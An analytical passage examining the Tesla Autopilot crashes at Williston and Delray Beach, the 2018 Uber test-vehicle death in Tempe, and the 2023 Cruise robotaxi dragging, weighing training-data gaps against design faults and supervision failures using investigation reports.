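A truck crossing a highway is not a rare event either. The NTSB cites research in which intersection crashes made up 36 per cent of all crashes. In a study of 17 kinds of crash involving heavy trucks, straight crossings at junctions without traffic lights ranked second in cost, at $3.8 billion a year. Crossing traffic is among the first hazards a learner driver meets, even though the white trailer and bright sky make the Williston crash sound like a freak event.

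### A similar crash in 2019

Almost three years later, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a truck that pulled out of a farm's driveway and crossed the highway at about 11 mph. The car hit the trailer at 69 mph, in a 55 mph zone, without braking. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed the driver.

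This car, which Tesla built after its break with Mobileye, had different hardware, with eight cameras, three of them facing forward. The crash happened at 6:17 in the morning, 27 minutes before sunrise, so the trailer could not have disappeared against a bright sky. This kind of failure therefore does not require a bright sky, although one may still have contributed at Williston.

The Delray Beach crash also provides the evidence missing from Williston. Tesla gave investigators forward-camera video that shows the truck crossing in front of the car. According to Tesla, however, the vision software did not consistently detect and track the truck, and its detections never matched those of the radar. The car still needed matching detections from both sensors before it would brake automatically. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the collision warning or emergency braking to activate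 for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed.

The published record does not show how many side views of trailers Tesla had used to train its newer software, so the inconsistent detection is not by itself evidence of missing examples. More data might have made the tracking steadier, but it would not have changed Tesla's decision about which collisions the system was supposed to prevent.

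### Who was supposed to be watching?

Autopilot was a level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road. Before the Williston crash, the driver had used it for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. The car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a visual warning seven times and sounded a chime six times, but he could clear each warning by briefly touching the wheel. The NTSB objected that steering-wheel contact is a poor measure of attention because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The agency could not determine why this driver was inattentive.

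Tesla's owner's manual stated that the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps and nothing crosses, but US-27A had junctions and driveways. NTSB board member Christopher Hart noted in a separate statement that the warning was ambiguous because US-27A is arguably a highway, and that few owners read the manual. The manual was also vaguer than some others. NHTSA found that BMW's manual warned drivers that the car's cruise control did not slow down for cross traffic, whereas Tesla's listed a few situations in which the car might miss a vehicle and added a general caution.

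The car had some of the information it needed to enforce the restriction. It used map data to classify roads and treated US-27A as a "preferred roadway", where the driver could set a speed of up to 90 mph. But Tesla used this classification to limit the speed, not to prevent the driver from turning Autopilot on. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. A system could follow this rule by recognising the type of road, even if it could not recognise a trailer.

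Tesla shortened the time that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel and added a lockout for those who ignored repeated warnings, but these changes made no difference at Delray Beach. The driver switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the first warning would have come only after about 25 seconds. The highway had 34 side roads and driveways along five miles, and he could still use Autopilot there.

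By January 2020, Tesla was the only one of the six manufacturers that had not formally answered the recommendations. In a related investigation, it told the NTSB that limits on the operational design domain did not apply to level 2 systems because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. Under that view, the driver has to know about a limitation that Tesla's engineers understood much better. NHTSA had no plans to check whether manufacturers restricted their systems to their operational design domains.

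The two agencies judged Tesla's design differently. NHTSA found no defect in 2017, because the car had performed as designed and its braking was in line with the rest of the industry. The NTSB attributed both crashes to the truck drivers' failure to give way and the Tesla drivers' overreliance on automation. It listed a design that let drivers stop paying attention as a contributing factor. For Delray Beach, it added that Tesla had failed to restrict where Autopilot could be used and that NHTSA had no method for checking such restrictions. The findings are compatible, since a car can perform as designed and match its competitors even if its design leaves an inattentive driver in foreseeable danger.

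### A known gap

The six questions give similar answers for both crashes.

| Question | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sensors register the hazard? | Unknown, because no images of the trailer survive | The camera did; the radar's role is unclear |
| Which stage went wrong? | Perception, including the rule for combining camera and radar | The same |
| Was the condition in the data or tests? | The camera chip's data did not treat trailer sides as targets, but industry tests had included crossing vehicles | Tesla has not published its data; the industry tests already existed |
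| Did the developers know of it? | Yes | Yes |
| Would added examples alone have prevented the harm? | Probably not | Doubtful, since braking still required the radar to agree |
| Would a simple rule have prevented it? | Probably, by keeping Autopilot off roads with cross traffic | Probably, by the same rule |

The last answer is only "probably" because a driver without Autopilot can also be inattentive, and the emergency braking would still not have responded to the truck. But the driver would have had to steer, which makes it harder to look away for seven seconds.

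The main technical cause was a known gap in what the braking system was designed to do, as much as in its training data. Both crashes also involved a failure of supervision by the drivers and by Tesla, which let them use Autopilot on those roads. If the radar did detect the Williston trailer and the software discarded the signal, the system also had a design fault.

The Williston crash therefore supports the claim that this data set was incomplete compared with the conditions cars meet on the road. The data set may still have been adequate for its own specification, which covered rear-end collisions. NHTSA's survey extends the finding to a dozen carmakers, but they are not independent examples of engineers overlooking something, because they had all left out the same condition, which their industry had studied and found too difficult.

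Engineers had listed the condition involved in the Williston crash, built a test for it and seen their systems fail that test five years before the driver died. The crash therefore does not support the claim that nobody can list the conditions on real roads.

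## Why did Uber's test vehicle not brake for a pedestrian in 2018?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when it was still more than twice its stopping distance away. It never braked for her, because its software discarded the record of her movement whenever it gave her a new label, and because Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking in an emergency. Gaps in the training data may explain why the labels kept changing, but the published evidence is not enough to establish this.

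Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with a lidar, eight radars, cameras and its own driving system. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, with one operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and the street lights were on. Herzberg was crossing from the median, the strip between the two directions of traffic, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away.

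Investigators used Uber's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The timeline below condenses the one in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
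| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two predictions above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
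| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly over the last few seconds, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

### Each new label erased her movements

The software labelled every object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted its path from the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and a goal assigned according to the label. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane.

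When the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It couldn't calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label lasted a little longer, the software used the goal associated with that label and predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along the lane beside the car. Neither prediction put Herzberg in the car's path, although she was walking towards it the whole time.

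One and a half seconds before impact, the lidar placed Herzberg partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to pass her on the right as if she were standing still. But she was walking to the right, and three-tenths of a second later she was fully in the lane, so the plan no longer worked.

### Uber gave pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk

According to the NTSB, Uber's software did not allow for people who cross between junctions. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It could still use the person's measured velocity to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and kept labeling them "pedestrian". A steady, correct label might therefore have saved Herzberg despite the missing goal, and so might a tracking history that was kept when the label changed.

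It is unclear why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB is inconsistent. In its factual account, it attributes the missing classification to her position away from a crosswalk. In its analysis, it says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and it attributes the wrong classifications to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

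More training examples of pedestrians might have helped if a trained model had failed to recognize the woman in the sensor data, but not if an engineer's rule had allowed the "pedestrian" label only near a crosswalk.

### The software held back its brakes

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 *g*) or by increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it added the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres.

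According to the NTSB's timeline, the system alerted the operator only when the one-second suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum instead describes the alert as simultaneous with the suppression.

If the hazard remained after one second, the software braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe, even though the brakes could decelerate the car at about 0.92 *g* on that road.

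### Was there enough distance to stop?

At 44 mph (19.7 metres per second), a car braking at a constant 7 m/s² stops in *v*²/2*a*, or about 28 metres. Uber's car would have needed about 41 metres, ignoring any other delays, because its software let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second. The car would have travelled about 25 metres in the 1.4 seconds it took to reach 7 m/s², slowing to 14.8 metres per second, and then another 16 metres before stopping.

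The radar first detected Herzberg at 350 feet (107 metres). To stop in time, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. That left the software more than three seconds after the first detection to work out that she was crossing.

The car was only about 22 metres from the pedestrian when it recognised the emergency. If it had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because the braking had too little time to build up. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the rate of build-up to 20 m/s³. With the higher limit and no suppression of braking, the same calculation gives an impact at a little over 20 mph. The restrictions on braking made the collision much more severe, but the software had also recognised the emergency too late to stop the car in time.

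### Was a person pushing a bicycle missing from the data?

Some researchers have treated the Tempe crash as a problem of rare or missing examples. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, cites the crash as one reason to detect inputs unlike the training data and to test systems on rare events. *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles* (2022) addresses the scarcity of recorded accidents by adding simulated crashes to the training data for camera-based object detectors, then tests the detectors on video of the Uber crash.

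To recognise Herzberg, the software needed examples of people with bicycles and people crossing roads, and ordinary driving supplies both. A recording of someone crossing safely in front of a distant car contains much the same information about what a pedestrian looks like as one of someone about to be hit, so the scarcity of crash recordings probably wasn't the problem here.

Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if each trip covered the whole loop. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks while the cars drove themselves. Uber trained operators for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies as pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk when testing in a city.

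The location also made a crossing more likely. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, with signs telling pedestrians not to cross. The city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on this stretch of road over 24 hours in June 2018, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number. Herzberg was crossing in the dark and between intersections. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable", noting that nearly 75 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70 per cent happen between intersections.

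This evidence shows that Uber knew people crossed in such places, but not that its training data contained enough of them. Cars can pass thousands of pedestrians without anyone labelling the recordings or using them to train a model. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) cites an earlier analysis of the organisational causes, which found that Uber was slow to learn from its road data because there was too much to review. Uber may therefore have had relevant recordings that it had not used.

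The combination of features may also have been harder to recognise than any one of them. Uber's labels included pedestrians and bicyclists, but a person walking beside a bicycle has some features of each. Seen from the side at night, Herzberg and her bicycle may have resembled few of the training examples for either label. A shortage of such examples might explain why the label changed between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but the changes might equally have come from sparse lidar measurements at long range, inconsistent labelling by Uber's staff, or thresholds that let the label change too easily.

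The NTSB did not publish an inventory of the training data or test results for people pushing bicycles, or identify which parts of the classifier Uber had trained and which it had written by hand. The investigation record also contains no replay of the crash in which the March 2018 model was retrained on more examples of people pushing bicycles, with nothing else changed.

Outsiders have tested other models on the released video, which lacks most of the data Uber's system had. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018) tests existing object recognisers on the dashboard footage. Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* reports that the company ran its software on the police video as it played on a television screen and got a clear detection about one second before impact. Mobileye was advertising its product, although the poor picture quality made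 detection harder.

Herzberg becomes visible in the camera recordings only about two seconds before impact, when the lidar had already been detecting her for more than three seconds. The lidar readings also produced the changing labels from 5.2 seconds before impact onwards. A detection on video one second before impact shows that the camera image contained a recognisable person, but the car was then less than 20 metres away and could not have stopped. These tests therefore can't show whether better training data would have corrected the labels early enough.

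### What the simulations show

Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched this system off whenever its own software was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

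After the crash, Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded in 20 versions of the crossing, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. According to the NTSB, the simulated system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down was enough to avoid her, without stopping, because it gave her time to walk out of the car's path.

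Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed, so it is weaker evidence about what a real car would have detected at night. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the simulation's result. The test replicated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

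These results weaken the claim that no one could have prepared for the crash. The car already had a commercially available braking system that would probably have prevented the death or made the collision much less severe. Uber later resolved the technical conflict between that system and its own by changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes, so that both systems could run together.

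Uber also changed its own software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression and allowed hard braking to soften an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence of how the change would work at 45 mph.

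The company then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that this version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. According to the company, the software began braking more than four seconds before the impact, early enough to prevent the collision.

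This replay is strong evidence against a sensor limit, because the later software worked with the same measurements. It is also the best available hint of a gap in the training data. Keeping her old positions and adding a goal for her would improve the predicted path, but neither change obviously explains why the software now recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber may have retrained the classifier on better examples. But it had also changed how the software combined its sensors, and it may have removed a rule that tied the pedestrian label to crosswalks.

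The replay cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, notes that the September version contained "other changes" besides the ones described. Uber also ran the simulation itself, six months after the crash, when it already had the recording, so the result is weak evidence about which examples the company lacked in March.

### The operator and the company

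Uber's design relied on the operator to act when the software withheld braking. She was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that she looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

An attentive operator would probably have had time to act. The radar first detected Herzberg while the car was still leaving a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. But the road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, and the investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and start braking. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at night could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres)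 away.

The operator had completed the loop 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing a system's failures when failures are rare, an effect it calls automation complacency. Uber had made the problem worse in autumn 2017 by reducing the crew from two people to one, who had to both watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet.

Uber had a camera facing the operator but seldom reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

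The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. According to Ryan et al., prosecutors announced in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

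### A design fault, with a possible gap in the data

The main technical cause was a design fault. The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, but Uber's software discarded the positions that would have shown her crossing. The software was also not designed to predict that pedestrians would cross away from crosswalks. This was a known gap, since Uber's own operators trained for such crossings, and nothing in the record shows that it came from a shortage of training examples. The crash was also a supervision failure by both the operator and the company.

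A gap in the training data is a plausible explanation, because the software kept changing its label for her and later software recognised her. Filling that gap might well have saved her life, since a steady "pedestrian" label would have allowed the software to predict her path from her velocity. Missing data fits the Tempe crash better than the Williston crash, where the Tesla would still have needed confirmation from its radar. But Uber could have prevented the death without any new examples, by keeping Volvo's braking system active or making sure that someone was watching the road.

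The NTSB accepted that a system under test would sometimes fail. It concluded that the danger to the public depended on the other safeguards, several of which Uber had removed.

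## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drag a pedestrian in 2023?

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its lane. The Cruise car stopped with her underneath it, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). It moved again because its software classified a frontal collision as a side impact, and because a wrong label in its map kept it from detecting that it had already stopped in a permitted place. Of the three famous cases, this one is the best evidence of an unforeseen gap, since nothing published shows that Cruise had listed such an event beforehand. However, Cruise could have prevented the dragging without foreseeing such an event.

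The fullest account comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Exponent relied on data and explanations from Cruise and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Smith notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that redactions conceal even how many cameras the car had.

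### Eight seconds before the impact and nine seconds after it

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car on the right. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled. Police cited both the woman and the driver for traffic violations and considered the driver most at fault.

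The timeline below combines Exponent's findings with the early speeds Koopman read from the firm's graphs. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | About 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the Nissan | 15.0 mph |
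| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software starts to lose track of her | About 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software starts to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
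| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheels triggers a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

### The software ignored a collision between two other road users

The car had been tracking the pedestrian for more than 30 seconds when she stopped in front of the Nissan. A learned model predicted how she and the Nissan would each move. According to Exponent, almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the two predicted paths were consistent with a collision. The planning software checked whether either path conflicted with the car's own, but not whether the Nissan might hit the pedestrian.

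The main problem was a design fault. As in the bus collision that March, the system had useful information and did not act on it. Better training data for the prediction model would not have changed what the planner checked. But Cruise redacted most of the description of the planner, so it is unclear whether engineers wrote this part by hand.

Checking for collisions between other road users would produce many false alarms, because pedestrians and drivers are often on crossing paths and nearly always avoid each other. But the car could have responded by slowing down, which would cause little disruption near a crosswalk. Instead, Koopman points out, it more than doubled its speed in the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent in its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian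 in a crosswalk to take care and to slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires.

If the car had stayed at 13.5 mph (6 metres per second), its speed when she left its lane, it would have been roughly 13 metres from the point of impact when she landed, instead of 6.5, going by the published speeds. Braking at 5 m/s² would then have taken less than 4 metres, so the car would have stopped well short of her even if it had taken just as long to react. A rule against accelerating towards an occupied crosswalk would have had roughly this effect, without the car having to predict what the Nissan would do.

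### A person on the roof of a car

The Nissan carried the pedestrian on its bonnet and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the Cruise car's software began to lose track of her. It recognised her only intermittently after that, and last did so 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. Exponent could follow her movements in the car's camera recordings, so the error arose in perception.

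Missing training data is a more plausible explanation here than for any other part of the crash. There are probably few recordings of a person tumbling over the roof of a moving car, and a model trained on people who stand, walk and run may fail to recognise a person in that position. Cruise could have added simulated falls to its training data before the crash, but the published analysis includes no test of whether this would have helped.

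The car might also have handled the situation without such examples. Koopman compares its behaviour to forgetting that a pedestrian was nearby. Someone who was a few feet away a second ago is still close, even if the software can no longer detect her. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Engineers could have programmed the Cruise car to keep a record of any pedestrian it lost track of and to drive cautiously until it detected her again.

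### The last moment to brake

The pedestrian landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her, when it was about 21.5 feet from the point of impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided touching her only if it had started to brake by that moment. It began to brake about half a second later, when its software detected something it could not identify in the road ahead. Braking during that half-second could have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

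Most people could not react in half a second. But a car that first noticed the danger when the pedestrian landed would have had to brake with no delay to avoid hitting her. It needed an earlier cue, and the obvious one was the Nissan's collision, which happened 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her and left about 2.1 seconds to start braking. Exponent nonetheless concludes in its summary that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Its stopping calculation supports this only if the car needed more than two seconds to react.

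Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It estimates that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver at the fast end of that range who saw the Nissan hit her would have braked 0.9 seconds before the second impact, just in time, but most drivers would have been too late. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, and that it excuses the car because a person could not have reacted fast enough, although the industry promotes automated vehicles partly on their fast reactions.

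### Why the car moved again

Cruise had designed its cars to either stay stopped or pull over out of traffic after a collision. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

According to Exponent, the root cause of the dragging was that the software misjudged where the car had hit the pedestrian. The software inferred the location from her positions just before the collision, which it had tracked with lidar. At such close range, the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and chose the response for a less severe collision.

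Although the lidar's view was limited, a camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs under the car but did not identify or track them. Cruise's design was at fault because it made the collision response depend on sensors with a blind spot close to the car.

According to Exponent, after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian or cyclist, so recognising the pedestrian as a person would not in itself have changed the car's response. More training examples of people lying on the road could have helped only if they had improved the estimate of her position.

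Even after the software chose the wrong response, the car should have stayed where it was. The response required it to stop in the outermost lane, where it already was. But Cruise's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. The error was in data the car used while driving, and more training examples would not have corrected it. Koopman argues that such errors are inevitable and that automated vehicles must be able to cope with them.

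The car began pulling over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a further crash. It could have continued for up to 100 feet but stopped after 20 because its left rear wheel was not turning at the same rate as the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. This check ended the dragging, although Cruise had not designed it to detect people.

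Cruise has not published its training data or its list of tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether either included the conditions behind these failures. No published document shows that the company knew of them before the crash. The table gives the answers to the other four questions.

| Failure | Did the sensors register the hazard? | Where did the error arise? | Would added examples alone have prevented it? | Would a simple rule have prevented the harm? |
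|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the Nissan's likely collision | Yes | Planning | Probably not | Probably, by not accelerating towards an occupied crosswalk |
| Lost track of the pedestrian | Yes | Perception | Possibly | Possibly, by keeping her on record |
| Braked late | Yes | Perception and planning | Possibly, if the car had recognised her sooner | Probably, by approaching more slowly |
| Classified the impact as a side impact | The camera did; the lidar mostly did not | Collision detection | Doubtful | Yes, by staying stopped |
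| Misjudged its lane | Unclear | Map | No | Yes, by staying stopped |
| Pulled over with her underneath | The camera did | Planned response to a collision | Doubtful | Yes, by staying stopped |

In the last three rows, the harm is the dragging. Staying stopped would not have prevented the first impact.

### "Insane hypothetical" or an event to expect?

Cruise's staff did not think the car should have anticipated the Nissan's collision. Officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise about this the day after the crash. The company's deputy general counsel then wrote to a vice president in government affairs that it was unrealistic to expect the car to predict another driver's hit-and-run and brake for it. The vice president complained that the officials asked "insane hypotheticals", and the lawyer agreed. Quinn Emanuel reproduced many of the staff's internal messages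 as images, which the software blogger Luu has transcribed.

When Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix, chief executive Kyle Vogt reportedly described the crash as an extremely rare "edge case". He and the chief operating officer decided to keep the cars running.

Exponent's report gives this view some support, because it found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. But a "fault" here means that something did not work as its designers intended. Koopman responds that developers must also look for functional insufficiencies, which can exist in a system that works as designed. Exponent also criticises the car's behaviour. It lists the failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter the car's lane as a contributing factor, and states that an alert driver would not have driven on after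 the impact without investigating.

Koopman replies more broadly that a driverless car will sometimes meet severe and unusual events it did not cause, and must respond reasonably to nearly all of them. Developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. For example, the pedestrian might have seen the Nissan coming and run back into the Cruise car's path. The car had reason to be careful around someone stranded in traffic, regardless of what happened next.

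Cruise's staff thought this exact sequence of events was too strange to expect. They and Koopman could both be right, because a car can be designed to respond cautiously to events that nobody has described. If Koopman is right, an incomplete list of conditions is normal and does not excuse the result.

The "insane hypothetical" also concerned only the first part of the crash: whether the car should have predicted the Nissan's collision, not whether a car should drive on after running someone over. In the same exchange, according to Luu's transcript, the lawyer called it a "bigger concern" that no regulator had yet noticed this second movement.

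### How strong is the case for an unforeseen gap?

The developers knew about the conditions involved in the Tesla and Uber crashes. Engineers had tested automatic braking against crossing vehicles years before the Williston crash, and Uber's operators routinely met pedestrians outside crosswalks. There is no similar evidence that Cruise knew of cases in which a pedestrian falls from another car into the path of one of its vehicles and ends up underneath. Its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, so the company had probably never recorded such a case.

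The evidence that nobody had foreseen the scenario is limited. A lawyer, a government-affairs executive and the chief executive called it unreasonable or an edge case, but they all spoke after the crash and had a company to defend. Their messages do not establish what Cruise's engineers had considered. Quinn Emanuel and Exponent excluded safety engineering practices from their reviews, so an earlier warning could exist without appearing in either report.

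The answer also depends on how one describes the condition. Although a pedestrian thrown from the roof of a Nissan is hard to foresee, it is not hard to foresee a person on the ground under the car after a collision, which is what made pulling over dangerous. When Cruise met NHTSA the next morning, someone said that moving was the last thing one would want to do with a pedestrian underneath. Quinn Emanuel's witnesses disagree about whether this person worked for Cruise or the regulator, but neither side seems to have disputed the remark.

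Cruise probably had not considered this kind of situation, but that does not establish a gap in its training data. Only the loss of tracking clearly suggests that training examples may have been missing. Better tracking might have prevented the dragging by correctly locating the pedestrian in front of the car, but the published evidence cannot confirm either point.

### The recall

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the driverless software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's recall report, the defect could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. NHTSA warned in its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), that the extra movement could increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

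Cruise stated in its recall filing that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary on 2 October. It described the remedy only as an update to the collision detection subsystem, so it is unclear whether engineers retrained a model, changed a threshold or added a rule. The recall did not address the robotaxi's late braking or its failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision.

In the same filing, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this subsystem once "every 10 million - 100 million miles" on average. It based the estimate on about three weeks of reviewing past driving data and running extensive simulations, but did not publish the calculation. The figure is for dangerous collisions involving the defect, not for how often another car will throw a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path. Even 10 million miles is about twice the distance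 Cruise's fleet had driven, so the company could easily have missed the problem in ordinary operation.

By the time of the recall, the California DMV had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, accusing the company of hiding the car's second movement. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise first met regulators, but that the company relied on a video to reveal it, and connection problems probably interrupted the video. The firm did not find that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators, but Smith concludes that Cruise misled the public and at some point did so intentionally.

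### A car that stays stopped

The car detected the collision and stopped within two seconds. If Cruise had required its cars to stay stopped after any collision until a remote operator had checked the scene, the car would still have hit the pedestrian and run over her, but it would not have dragged her. The rule would have prevented the dragging even though the software misjudged the side of the impact and the map was wrong.

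An operator could have checked quickly, because Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over. One operator reportedly saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, though Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operator to confirm this. Emergency responders who arrived a few minutes later asked the centre to keep the car where it was.

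The rule could have been written without foreseeing this crash, because it applies whether the car has hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or a fallen branch, and however the object got there. Koopman proposes a stricter condition, that a car should not move until it is certain where every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone underneath. This would be safer if the car's perception were reliable, but in this crash perception had just failed. Waiting for a person adds a check that does not depend on the same software.

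The rule could fail if the car did not detect a light collision or if the operator misread the scene. Cruise's incident team initially graded this crash as minor. Koopman argues that Cruise had removed human safety drivers too early, because a safety driver could have slowed down when the pedestrian became stranded and would have known not to drive on after hitting her.

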